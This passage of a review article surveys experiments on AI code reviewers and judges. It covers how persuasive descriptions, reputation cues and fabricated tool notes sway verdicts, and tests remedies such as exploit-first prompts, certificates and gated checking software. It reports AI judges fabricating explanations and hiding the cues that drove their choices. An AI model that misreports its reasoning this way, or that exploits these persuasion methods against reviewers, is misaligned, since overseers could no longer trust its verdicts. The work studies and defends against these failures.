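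Reputation changed detection by an average of 17.0 points for flaw types that need reasoning and 8.6 points for those with a visible pattern. For anchoring, the averages were 16.8 and 10.5. Shahriar and colleagues suggest that a model is close to undecided about the less obvious flaws, so a small push is enough to change its verdict. The sentence about keeping development running smoothly was strong enough to suppress detection of both groups almost equally.

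The invoice leak resembles information exposure, one of the types of flaw that need reasoning, so a phrase such as "routine clean-up" could do the most harm in cases like this.

### Persuasive language in mathematics grading

AI reviewers outside security can be swayed too. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 AI judges to score solutions to mathematics problems from six benchmarks on a scale of 0 to 5. Every solution contained a deliberate error. The judges scored each solution with and without seven kinds of persuasive language, including flattery, pity and claims of expert approval.

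The largest increase from single persuasion techniques was 8%, when GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score on one benchmark rose from 3.88 to 4.19. The most effective technique appealed to consistency with the judge's supposed earlier decisions. Pairs of techniques worked better, and raised one judge's average by as much as 10.6%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant. Some appeals backfired. Claiming that most people agreed with the solution lowered GPT-4o's average score on all six benchmarks.

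Most of these changes are modest, and because every solution was wrong, the experiment can't separate a threshold shift from worse discrimination.

Detailed but false technical arguments can also win a model's approval, as Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) found in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* and Kim and Khashabi (2025) found in *Challenging the Evaluator*.

### Explanations written after the verdict

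Shahriar and colleagues already required something like a mechanism. Their answer format had a field for a line number and another for an explanation of at most ten words, but the verdicts still shifted. This doesn't necessarily count against requiring a mechanism, because the order of the fields matters.

The format put the verdict first, followed by the location, the model's confidence and the explanation. The prompt forbade any text before these fields. Language models of this kind write an answer from beginning to end, so unless a model reasoned privately beforehand, it committed to a verdict before naming a line or a flaw. It could leave the line number empty, and the procedure had no step for rejecting a wrong explanation. Ten words are also too few for the earlier account of the invoice leak.

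The experiment therefore shows that explanation fields do not keep a verdict steady when the model fills them in after giving the verdict and nobody checks them. It did not test a reviewer that must name the mechanism first, or one whose answer fails if the mechanism is wrong.

The unchecked explanations were often wrong even when the verdict was right. GPT 5.2 approved nine flawed functions under both the neutral prompt and the junior developer's name, but rejected them under the security engineer's. Its explanations identified the real flaw in only two of the nine cases, were partly correct in two, and were clearly wrong in five. In one case, a file with duplicate names could crash the program, but the model reported a nonexistent problem with a pointer to memory that was no longer valid. Nine cases are too few for a reliable rate, but *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* (Hu, Ahir and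 colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a larger manual audit, where about 60% of the correct vulnerability verdicts examined came with fabricated or unverifiable claims.

Asking for the explanation before the verdict may do little without a check on the explanation. *Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) compared both orders in three models on fact verification. Accuracy differed by less than three percentage points between the orders, and one model did slightly better with the verdict first. One model, LLaDA, fills in its answer in steps and doesn't have to write from left to right. It settled on a verdict within the first few steps, whichever order the prompt requested.

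*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that AI judges assessing open-ended answers were more likely to approve good answers but less likely to reject bad ones when they gave the verdict before the critique. Verdict-first judges still had the highest overall accuracy in five of eight settings, so explaining first was not clearly better.

Reasoning before answering can strengthen a bias. When Hwang and colleagues asked one judge, Qwen 2.5 14B, to reason step by step before scoring, persuasion tended to have a larger effect because the persuasive language entered the judge's reasoning. According to *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026), reasoning can reduce a model's tendency to side with a user or an authority, but it can also hide that tendency. When reasoning made the tendency worse, models made calculation errors or invented facts that supported the biased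 answer.

### Telling reviewers to ignore the context

A simpler remedy is to tell the reviewer to consider only the work itself. When Hwang and colleagues told the same judge to ignore persuasion, the instruction weakened some techniques, including appeals to consistency and pity, but did little against others.

Shahriar and colleagues tested two such instructions in a simulated code review. They took flawed functions that each model had correctly rejected, added misleading reassurance, and counted how many the model then approved. The general instruction told the model to judge only the code's logic. The detailed one also listed the kinds of text to distrust and warned that the code's submitter had written such text. The table shows the share of these functions each model approved.

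| Reviewer | No instruction | General instruction | Detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | 93% | 88% | 88% |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 93% | 83% | 49% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 89% | 87% | 68% |
| Mistral Small 3 | 75% | 64% | 39% |
| GPT 5.2 | 33% | 18% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 45% | 27% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16% | 21% | 25% |

The detailed instruction helped GPT and Gemini a great deal. It helped most of the open models too, but each still approved at least 39% of the flawed functions. Claude started with the lowest rate and did worse with either instruction.

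Even the improvements for GPT and Gemini are hard to interpret, because this test included only flawed functions. GPT already flagged 86% of the sound C and C++ functions with the neutral prompt, so the instruction may just have restored its tendency to reject code.

The conference reviewers who accepted the study pointed out that Shahriar and colleagues never tried removing the text altogether. The researchers answered that a description can explain what a change is meant to do, which the code alone may not reveal. They suggest, but have not tested, hiding the description while the model judges security, then showing it when the model separately judges whether the code does what its author intended.

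### False assurances and false alarms

Most of the context given to reviewers in these experiments was too vague to check. For example, telling a reviewer that an analysis marked a function "vulnerable" doesn't identify which code to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) instead studied claims about particular operations in the code, which a model could confirm or refute by reading the function.

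They wrote an analysis program for C and C++ that lists risky operations, such as reading from an array, and notes which checks protect each one. They then showed models flawed functions and their repaired versions, with either true or fabricated notes. The fabricated notes either listed a missing check as present in a flawed function (a false assurance) or listed a present check as missing from a repaired function (a false alarm). For comparison, the same model also reviewed the function with true notes about the same operations. The study covered 916 pairs of functions, 11 model configurations from four vendors and 16,572 reviews.

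True notes raised accuracy by about two percentage points in the two configurations that reviewed functions with the full set, which is within the range of chance. False assurances had a larger effect, lowering deepseek-chat's detection rate on 83 flawed functions from 75% with true notes to 64%. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao later tested lost 13 to 19 points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, because the model examined the flagged operation and found the supposedly missing check.

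To compare the two effects, Liu and Gao measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

$$A = \Delta_{\text{assurance}} - \Delta_{\text{alarm}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{assurance}}$ is the increase in "safe" verdicts when false assurances replace true notes, and $\Delta_{\text{alarm}}$ is the increase in "vulnerable" verdicts when false alarms replace them. If models followed both kinds of false note equally, $A$ would be zero. Across the seven later models, false assurances moved verdicts 11 points towards "safe", while false alarms moved them 6 points away from "vulnerable". The average asymmetry was 0.16, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.24. Liu and Gao set this hypothesis and its analysis before running those models, but published the record only afterwards.

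This qualifies the conclusion that context only shifts the threshold. A vague warning made most reviewers reject more of everything, but a warning about a specific missing check prompted them to look for it, and they could then see from the code if the warning was wrong. Specific assurances did not have this benefit. For example, one fabricated note said that line 12 checked a value before it was used, but line 12 contained only a `return` statement. Like the login.py approval, the note cited a real line that did not support the claim.

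The models' written answers suggest why. The model deepseek-chat disputed the note in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances. When Liu and Gao asked it in a separate call to verify each claim, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. So it could usually recognize a false assurance but often didn't verify it. Refuting an assurance is still harder, because the model has to establish that a check is absent from the code, whereas to refute an alarm it only has to find one. On 57 pairs that had both kinds of note, the model refuted every false alarm in 48 repaired functions but every false assurance in only 36 flawed ones.

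### Checking the claims separately

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to present the notes, after a small preliminary test had shown that more structure can make a review worse. With the notes presented as ordinary facts, deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 11 of 30 pairs. When it had to work through the same notes as a checklist, it did so in only five or six, because it approved more functions after completing the list.

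Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify was the most promising of the first four methods in the main study. It raised detection under false assurances from 64% to 82% on the functions used to compare the methods. On different functions, detection rose only from 38% to 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Part of the original gain probably came from choosing the best of several prompts on the same small sample. Any study that reports a successful prompt without testing it on new cases runs this risk.

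The other three did little. Instructing reviewers to quote the relevant code before relying on a note produced an 11-point gain that was not statistically significant. Printing the cited source line beside the note had no effect, even when the line contradicted the note. Removing all assurances did not help when they were false, and it lowered detection by 10 points when they were true.

The method that still worked on new functions used a separate call to check every claim against the code. The reviewer then received the confirmed notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On 300 unseen pairs, deepseek-chat's detection under false assurances rose from 54% to 66%, with no loss of accuracy when the notes were true. Showing the refuted claims seems to matter, since simply withholding them produced about half the gain during development.

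Another method required the reviewer to reach a verdict before seeing the notes, then reconsider after reading them. In development, this was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, with a five-point gain, but it did little to protect against false assurances.

The separate check worked less well for a second model, qwen-plus. Its detection under false assurances rose from 78% to 84%, which was not statistically significant, and it disputed the notes about as often as before. The check also doubles the number of model calls per review, though the added call is short. One advantage over all the instructions that Liu and Gao tried is that the reviewer no longer has to decide which claims to re-examine.

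## Experiments that ask for an exploit, an explanation or a fix

Shahriar and colleagues let their reviewers give a verdict and then explain it in ten words. Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested a much stronger requirement in *MOSAIC-BENCH*. A reviewer could reject a code change only after writing an attack that exploited it.

### Writing the attack before the verdict

Steinberg and Gal used 199 flawed changes to web applications. Each change came with a short program that attacked a running copy of the application, so nobody had to rely on an AI judge's opinion about which changes were vulnerable. When they repeated 100 successful attacks and checked the results by hand, all 100 were real.

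With the neutral prompt, the reviewer acted as a senior engineer, assessed the code's quality and correctness, and approved or declined the change with a short reason. With the exploit prompt, it acted as a penetration tester, someone who attacks a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. It had to work through three steps:

1. List every function, web address or setting that the change affects.
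2. Write an attack for a user with few privileges, including the exact web request, the expected response and the protection that the change removed or bypassed. If no attack works, write "No exploit found."
3. Name the type of attack and the matching entry in the standard list of software weaknesses. Decline the change if there is a working exploit, and approve it otherwise.

In the invoice example, the second step should produce Ann's request for invoice 1002. The table shows the share of the 199 flawed changes that each reviewer approved. In the middle column, the reviewer had the neutral prompt but could also search the rest of the code.

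| Reviewer | Neutral prompt, change only | Neutral prompt, all the code | Exploit prompt, change only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1% | 8.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6% | 13.1% | 5.5% |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6% | 13.1% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 4 | 59.8% | 70.9% | 11.6% |

All five reviewers missed fewer flaws with the exploit prompt. Sonnet's missed flaws fell from 43 to 6. Gemma, a small open model that costs about a tenth of a cent per review, missed fewer flaws with the exploit prompt than any of the four larger models did with the neutral prompt and the same material.

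GPT 5.4 gained the least. It did better with the neutral prompt and all the code than with the exploit prompt and only the change. Steinberg and Gal report no results for the exploit prompt with all the code. That combination would matter for the invoice change, where the answer depends on `find_invoice`.

### Role, task and burden of proof

The exploit prompt changed the reviewer's role, task and burden of proof at once, so the experiment can't show which change helped. The role alone might account for much of the gain. Shahriar and colleagues raised detection by 16 points just by asking reviewers to look for violations of security guidelines, without requiring an exploit. To separate the effects, researchers would have to test a prompt that assigns the role of penetration tester without requiring an exploit, and another that assigns the role of senior engineer and requires one.

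Requiring a mechanism only for rejections favors false acceptances, so the burden of proof on its own should have increased misses. Misses fell anyway, perhaps because looking for an attack helped the reviewers find more of them. But the reviewers may also have written an exploit whenever a change looked suspicious, whether or not the exploit would work. Nobody appears to have run the reviewers' exploits. The attack programs were Steinberg and Gal's own, and a reviewer that rejected a flawed change because of an imaginary attack got the same credit as one that found the real flaw.

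The choice of test cases may also have exaggerated the gain. Steinberg and Gal write that they curated the changes against reviewers with neutral prompts, but an appendix describes a selection process with no feedback from reviewers. If they did favor changes that reviewers with neutral prompts had missed, the miss rates for those prompts are too high, and almost any new prompt would have looked like an improvement.

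### One false alarm rate for five reviewers

All 199 changes were flawed, so they can't be used to measure false rejections. Steinberg and Gal measured those only for Gemma with the exploit prompt. It declined 28 (4.6%) of 608 ordinary changes that eight open-source projects had merged during 2025. The rate was zero in two of the projects and 12% in another.

Without a figure for how many merged changes Gemma declined with the neutral prompt, a threshold shift remains possible. With the exploit prompt, Gemma caught 88.4% of the flawed changes and declined 4.6% of the merged ones, which gives a $d'$ of about 2.9 by the formulas given earlier. With the neutral prompt it caught 40.2%. To have the same $d'$ there, it would have to have declined fewer than one in a thousand merged changes, which is conceivable because it approved most of the flawed ones. But if it declined even 1%, its $d'$ was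 about 2.1, and the exploit prompt improved its discrimination.

This calculation treats the merged changes as sound versions of the 199 flawed ones, but they were probably easier to approve than such versions would be. A harder test would use safe changes that look dangerous, such as the deleted ownership check on a site where `find_invoice` already filters by customer. The calculation can't be done for the other four models because there is no false alarm rate for them.

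In the earlier queue of 1,000 changes, 50 of which are flawed, Gemma would catch about 44 of the flawed ones and wrongly decline about 44 sound ones.

### Asking for explanations and fixes

*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) measured both kinds of error, with discouraging results. The study gave five models a written requirement and a short program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. The programs came from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and each task had a correct version and a buggy one. The simplest prompt required only a yes or no, the second added an explanation, and the third required both an explanation and corrected code whenever the answer was no.

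GPT-4o rejected 26% of the correct HumanEval programs when it gave only a verdict, 59% when it also had to explain, and 73% when it had to explain and fix. With only a verdict, it accepted just 2% of the buggy programs, so there was little room to reduce false acceptances. Averaged over all models and benchmarks, asking for an explanation and a fix raised false rejections from 41.9% to 60.7% and lowered false acceptances from 11.5% to 7.9%. These averages imply that the models became stricter (the threshold $c$ moved from −0.50 to −0.84) and, if anything, slightly worse at telling correct programs from buggy ones ($d'$ fell from 1.40 to 1.14).

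Mistral Small 3.1 was an exception. When it had to explain but not fix, it rejected fewer correct programs on all three benchmarks and accepted more buggy ones on two of them.

The explain-and-fix prompt may encourage rejections because asking for a repair suggests that the code is broken, although the extra work applied only to rejections and might be expected to discourage them. The wording of the request was enough to cause GPT-4o's additional rejections. Working through the explanation can't have caused them, because the prompt asked for the verdict first and GPT-4o does not reason privately before it answers.

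Jin and Chen also sorted the models' 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code. In 48%, the model claimed broadly that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input on which it would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had invented, 13% on a nonexistent error at a boundary, such as counting one item too few, and 12% on a misreading of the requirement. Jin and Chen suggest that reviewers should have to quote the violated part of the requirement and supply a failing input, which would make such claims falsifiable, but they did not test this.

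### Correct programs that were wrong

*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, November 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models. Farrag reused the original programs and prompts, added Java versions of the HumanEval tasks, and checked whether the programs labeled correct really were.

Many labels were unreliable, especially in MBPP. The released code defined the MBPP tests but never ran them, so every program that loaded passed, including 252 buggy ones. The benchmark's 533 pairs also came from only 91 tasks, so each program labelled correct appeared about six times. Eight of these programs were faulty, and they appeared 46 times in total. Whenever a reviewer rejected one of them, the scoring recorded a false rejection.

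Conversely, 28 of the MBPP programs labelled buggy were apparently correct apart from their indentation, which Jin and Chen's prompt told reviewers to ignore. If a reviewer followed that instruction and accepted one of these programs, it counted as a false acceptance.

Farrag first ran every program against the strongest available public tests and dropped those whose labels didn't hold up, which left 1,036. Farrag then looked for inputs that would break the remaining programs labeled correct, concentrating on those that reviewers had rejected, and found real defects in 79 of them. Some Java programs, for instance, failed on very large numbers. The last systematic check exposed 39 of these defects. In 29 of those cases, a reviewer had already named the defect when it rejected the program, but the rejection had counted as a false alarm because the benchmark labeled the program correct.

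| Study and labels | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, explain and fix | False acceptances, verdict only | False acceptances, explain and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% | 11.5% | 7.9% |
| Farrag, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| Farrag, after stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Farrag, corrected labels | 3.7% | 5.9% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

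The faulty labels explain only part of the difference between the two studies. The first two rows use the same labels, yet the increase in false rejections is 18.8 points in one and 5.4 in the other. The models, their settings and the date all changed between the studies, and Farrag could not separate their effects. Among the newer models, correcting the labels reduced the increase from 5.4 points to 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 3.2). In every row, asking for an explanation and a fix multiplied false rejections by a similar factor, between 1.4 and 1.6.

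Farrag added the analysis in the last row after seeing the main results. Its rates may be slightly too low because the search for defects concentrated on rejected programs, so accepted programs with undiscovered defects still count as correct approvals. The false rejection rate also depends on what counts as a defect, rising from 5.0% to 8.7% if programs that fail only at the limits of a number's range are treated as correct.

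With the corrected labels, $c$ moves from −0.27 to −0.42 and $d'$ from 4.11 to 3.97. This again looks like a threshold shift, though a much smaller one. But the reviewers already caught 99% of the buggy programs when they gave only a verdict, so a better way of reviewing could hardly have raised the detection rate. Steinberg and Gal's reviewers missed between 18% and 60% of the flaws with the neutral prompt, so they had far more room to improve. The two results are compatible if having to name a mechanism mainly helps reviewers find flaws they would otherwise overlook.

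Requiring an explanation and a fix also seems to cause fewer extra rejections of correct programs in more capable models. After the stronger tests but before the final corrections, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected correct programs 7.8 points more often under this requirement, while the larger Claude Opus 5.5 rejected them 1.9 points more often. Farrag found a similar difference between two Qwen models.

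### What a developer gets in return

Among 3,643 correct rejections of buggy programs in Farrag's study, AI judges found that 99.5% of the explanations identified the planted defect. The proposed fixes passed the task's tests in 93.1% of cases, or 85.1% on the two strongest sets of tests.

Jin and Chen had reported much lower figures, with explanations matching the type of bug in 38% to 75% of correct rejections, depending on the model and benchmark. Their measure was harder to satisfy because they compared the explanation with a category such as "missing logic" or "value misuse", and a reviewer can point to the right line but put the mistake in a different category. Farrag's judges compared the explanation with the exact change that had introduced the bug.

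Farrag estimates that in a set of 100 programs, 10 of them buggy, either prompt would catch 9.9 of the buggy ones. The explain-and-fix prompt would also produce 2.0 more false rejections and 9.2 fixes that pass the tests. A developer who reads the reviews may well find the fixes worth the extra false rejections. An automated pipeline that uses only the verdict would get the extra false rejections without using the fixes.

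In a short program with a single planted bug, a reviewer has few other problems to blame by mistake. In *When AI Agrees Too Much*, Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues (2026) manually checked correct detections in real vulnerable files with a median length of about 700 lines. Between 46% and 71% of these detections gave the wrong reason, depending on the model.

### Running the proposed fix

A proposed fix has an advantage over an explanation because software can run it. Jin and Chen built a filter that runs the original program and the fix on the same tests, plus some additional inputs. If both pass and always give the same output, the fix has changed nothing that matters, and the filter overturns the reviewer's rejection of the original. The filter also overturns the rejection if the original passes and the fix fails. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.

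The filter lowered the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, with slightly more false acceptances for most models. So software could correct many of the false rejections caused by asking for a fix, at least when good tests were available. A change that adds a new feature may not have tests yet.

When Farrag repeated this step on the Python programs, the filter overturned only 62 of the 195 rejections counted as false, partly because many of the rejections were justified. In 64 cases, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on an input that the requirement allowed, and in 57 of those the requirement supported the fix.

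Farrag also allowed OpenAI's Codex agent, using GPT-6.2 Astra, to run code during its reviews. It accepted none of 157 buggy programs but rejected 26 of 143 labeled correct, or 18%. It ran commands in 171 of its 300 reviews, but in 168 of those it first replaced the submitted program with its own rewrite and ran only the rewrite. That can show that the rewrite works, but it can't produce a witness that the original was broken. A reviewer of the invoice change would be doing the same if it restored the ownership check, saw the site refuse Ann's request, and reported the leak as confirmed.

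### Whether the reason leads to the verdict

Some of the models' explanations did not lead to their verdicts. Jin and Chen had GPT-4o check whether each explanation supported the accompanying verdict. It found 61 contradictions in its own reviews, and in 93% of them it had rejected a program that its explanation described as correct. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced 147 contradictions, and in 88% of them it approved a program and then described defects in it.

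Putting the reason first gives it a chance to affect the verdict. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied AI judges that choose the better of two responses. A sound choice should stay the same when the two responses swap places. In 924 pairs, the judge did not open its answer with a verdict. When the researchers forced a verdict from the judge's first word, swapping the responses changed the choice in 89.7% of these pairs. When they let the judge write out its answer first, swapping changed the choice in 47.5%. Judges that did open with a verdict reasoned their way to the other response in at most 5.5% of pairs.

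Writing before deciding therefore made these judges less dependent on an irrelevant detail, but not much more accurate. Accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found a clearer benefit on easy comparisons, where judges generally did worse without a prior explanation. On hard comparisons, weaker models often did much worse without one, but a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Together with the small and inconsistent effects of order described earlier, these results suggest that reasons sometimes influence verdicts, and that putting the reason first is at best a modest improvement.

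A reason written before the verdict can still leave out what decided it. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), labels dating one answer to 2025 and the other to 1950 shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points on a set of factual questions. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) reports that judges rarely mention such labels in their written reasons. Two models acknowledged the dates, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. An audit of the written reasons would therefore miss much of this influence.

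Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, looked for a connection inside the model between its stated reason and its verdict. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with statements identifying a vulnerability and suppressed it while the model analyzed code. The verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This suggests that the stated reason and the verdict share a cause, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

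Their study also shows why a sincere reason isn't necessarily a good one. They gave three AI judges the code and the reference answer and had them assess security analyses by three models. The judges labeled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, a model claimed that a program reserved too little memory for two copies of a piece of text. In C, a null character marks the end of a text, and the model argued that null characters in the middle would make the program underestimate the length. But the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it, so the memory is sufficient. All three judges accepted the analysis, but two human reviewers rejected it. Stricter instructions required the judges to find quoted code for every condition of an attack, but the judges then accepted almost no analysis as correct.

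If somebody sends Ann's request and gets Ben's invoice, that shows the flaw is real, and it no longer matters whether the reviewer made up its explanation after reaching its verdict. If nobody runs a test, or if the verdict is an approval that no single test can confirm, the reader has to trust that the reviewer considered the evidence it describes.

### Persuasion and a required mechanism in the same experiment

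No safety study appears to have varied both the persuasive text and the requirement to name a mechanism. Such an experiment would show whether reviewers that must name a mechanism are harder to persuade into a wrong verdict. Steinberg and Gal varied the requirement but did not test persuasive descriptions of the changes. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) paired vulnerable changes with 15 kinds of persuasive description but used one standard review prompt throughout.

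The closest match is *Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026), which asked five small open models to choose the better of two summaries. In most tests, one model had written both summaries as paraphrases with the same content, so any steady preference had to come from something other than content. The researchers then added misleading labels about who had written each summary, padded one summary with redundant text, or made its tone more confident.

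The judges worked in one of three ways. Some gave a verdict followed by a brief explanation. Others first considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. The rest had to write notes on each of those criteria, quoting the texts, and then score from the notes alone without changing them.

When Tapwal and colleagues showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, judges using either of the first two methods changed their verdict in 75% to 85% of cases, compared with 5% to 22% for judges using locked notes. A more confident tone moved 4% to 11% of verdicts towards the confident summary when judges explained afterwards, and at most 2% when they worked from locked notes. Judges were more susceptible to tone when they considered the criteria without locking any evidence, and 8% to 14% of their verdicts moved. A confident tone can presumably earn credit for fluency, so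 a list of criteria may give persuasive writing another way to influence the verdict.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the locked notes improved judgment. With no labels shown, judges with locked notes declared a tie in 82% to 94% of comparisons, while judges that explained afterwards almost never did. A tie was the right answer for these pairs, but a judge that had become reluctant to choose would also look resistant to persuasion. Distinguishing the two would require pairs in which one summary is clearly better. Tapwal and colleagues also report no confidence intervals. In addition, quoting a summary is much easier than explaining how an attack would work.

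A version for code review would need flawed and sound changes, each with a plain and a persuasive description, and reviewers with and without the requirement to name a mechanism. It would also have to run the exploits the reviewers name. Otherwise, a reviewer that invented an attack in response to an alarming description would appear to have found a real one.

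## Experiments that require cited code and check it

A reviewer that only has to write an exploit can make one up, and showing that the exploit is fake requires a working copy of the program. Researchers can instead make the reviewer record which code it read and what that code does before it gives a verdict. Some researchers don't check this record, while others use ordinary software to check parts of it and block a verdict until the record meets fixed conditions.

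### A form to complete before answering

In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) gave a model pairs of patches (code changes) that different coding agents had produced for the same bug. The model had to predict whether the project's tests would give the same results with both patches. It could search and read the whole project but could not run it. The researchers took the correct answers from test runs.

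With the ordinary prompt, the model explained its thinking however it liked and answered yes or no. The other prompt contained a form, which Ugare and Chandra call a certificate, with six parts:

1. A definition. Two patches are equivalent if every existing test gives the same result with both.
2. Premises. The model states which files each patch changes and how, and what behavior the tests check.
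3. Claims about tests. For each relevant test, the model predicts a pass or a failure with each patch, traces the code that leads to that result, and notes whether the two results match.
4. Edge cases, limited to those that the existing tests exercise.
5. A counterexample, or a reason why none exists. To call the patches different, the model must name a test that passes with one and fails with the other. To call them equivalent, it must explain why no test does so.
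6. A conclusion that applies the definition to the predicted results.

One pair of patches came from Django, a toolkit for building websites in Python. Django printed two-digit years incorrectly for dates before the year 1000, and both patches tried to fix this. The year 476, for example, should print as 76. Patch 1 called a function named `format` to write the year with four digits, then kept the last two. Patch 2 divided the year by 100 and printed the remainder with two digits.

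With the ordinary prompt, the model assumed that `format` was Python's built-in function, which would turn 476 into "0476". The last two characters of that are "76". Patch 2 also produces "76", so the model judged the patches equivalent.

When the model had to complete the certificate, it looked up what `format` referred to. At line 340 of the same file, it found Django's own `format` function, which expects a date. Python searches the current file for a name before it checks its built-in functions, so patch 1 calls Django's version. That version crashes when it tries to read a day of the month from the number 476. The model then gave the test for years before 1000 as its counterexample, because that test fails with patch 1 and passes with patch 2.

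A reviewer of the invoice change needs to take the same step with `find_invoice`.

### A gain mostly on equivalent patches

Ugare and Chandra tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 170 pairs they selected for difficulty. Its accuracy rose from 78.2% with the ordinary prompt to 88.8% with the certificate, which implies 133 and 151 correct answers.

| | Ordinary prompt | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalent pairs judged correctly | 78 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
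| Different pairs judged correctly | 55 of 70 | 58 of 70 |
| Average steps per pair | 10.1 | 28.2 |

Of the 18 additional correct answers, 15 were on equivalent pairs. If a claimed difference counts as an alarm, the false alarm rate fell from 22% to 7% and detection rose slightly. By the earlier formulas, $d'$ increased from 1.56 to 2.42 and $c$ from −0.01 to 0.26, so discrimination improved and the model's threshold for raising an alarm rose a little. A likely reason is that the model could no longer label two patches different just because they looked different, and had to find a test that would tell them apart.

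The model also took about 2.8 times as many steps with the certificate. Ugare and Chandra did not test an ordinary prompt that made the model explore the project as thoroughly, so the extra reading may explain the gain. This might not matter to a team that wants better reviews, as long as the certificate reliably gets the model to do that reading.

In 12 of the 19 remaining errors, the model called a pair equivalent when it wasn't. It typically hadn't followed every relevant path through the code, or had overlooked something that a test checks. These would be the more serious mistakes in code review, and the certificate reduced them only from 15 to 12.

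A second experiment compared 200 randomly chosen patches with the known correct fix. The certificate raised the accuracy of Opus 4.5 from 87.0% to 93.0% and that of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 84.5% to 91.5%. Ugare and Chandra found that in the cases Opus still got wrong, it sometimes assumed what a function did without tracing it, despite the instructions. It guessed the behavior of outside libraries from their function names when the source wasn't available. It also noticed real differences and dismissed them as irrelevant to the tests. A model can make all of these mistakes and still fill in every field of the certificate, so the paper's claim that the agent "cannot skip cases or make unsupported claims" is too strong.

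The benefit was less consistent on other tasks. On 90 bugs, the certificate raised the rate at which Opus found the faulty lines within five guesses from 43.3% to 47.8%, but lowered Sonnet's from 31.1% to 30.0%. On 15 questions about how code behaves, Opus improved from 78.3% to 87.0%, while Sonnet barely changed.

One of those questions was whether a program needed its check for an empty directory name. Opus traced five functions, found a real case where the name could be empty, and concluded that the check was necessary. The check was redundant because later code already handled that case, but the detailed trace made the wrong answer more convincing. A reviewer would make the same mistake if it rejected the invoice change on a site where `find_invoice` already filters by customer.

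### Software that can refuse a verdict

In Agentic Interpretation, He and colleagues use ordinary software to check the model's work as it is written, whereas nobody checks Ugare and Chandra's certificate while the model writes it. The model submits one record at a time, such as a claim about a test with a reference to the relevant line. The software admits the record or refuses it with a reason, and grades the evidence on the scale described earlier, from open to witnessed. It keeps every admitted record and shows the model which requirements remain unmet. When the model proposes a verdict, the software checks it against all the admitted records before accepting it.

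He and colleagues mainly tested this by having a model predict whether a patch would pass its tests, again without running any code. For each test in a sample, the model has to record which part of the program the test exercises, how the patched code behaves there compared with correct code, and whether the test will pass. The description of the behavior must cite a file and line. The model also has to write the strongest case against its own verdict and name the test it is least sure about.

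If the model has recorded that a test will fail, the software accepts only a rejection. If every recorded prediction is a pass, the model still can't approve the patch until it has done three more things:

- It must state whether each test it expects to pass exists in the patched project.
- It must work out the result of its least certain test a second time.
- It must account for the tests it did not trace, citing code that shows why they are not a concern, or record that there are none.

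He and colleagues put these duties on approval because an approval is otherwise easy to assert. The software can confirm that the model completed the second derivation and that its result matches, but not that the model thought about the test from scratch.

The model has 60 turns. If it can't satisfy the gate by then, the run ends without a verdict and counts as an error.

### Did the gate improve judgment?

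He and colleagues score reviewers mainly by F1 on bad patches, which combines precision (the share of the reviewer's rejections that were right) and recall (the share of bad patches that the reviewer rejected).

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

On 128 patches, half of them bad, the open model GLM-5 had an F1 score of 0.256 as a plain agent, 0.268 with Ugare and Chandra's certificate, and 0.543 with Agentic Interpretation. F1 alone can't show whether the higher score came from telling good patches from bad ones more accurately or from a change in the threshold for rejecting them. The accuracy figures can be used to estimate how many patches each reviewer got right. Each cell shows how many of the 64 bad patches the reviewer caught, then how many of the 64 good ones it wrongly rejected.

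| Reviewer | Plain agent | Certificate without a gate | Agentic Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 10, 4 | 11, 7 | 28, 12 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 6, 0 | 6, 4 | 24, 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29, 4 | 28, 4 | 35, 9 |

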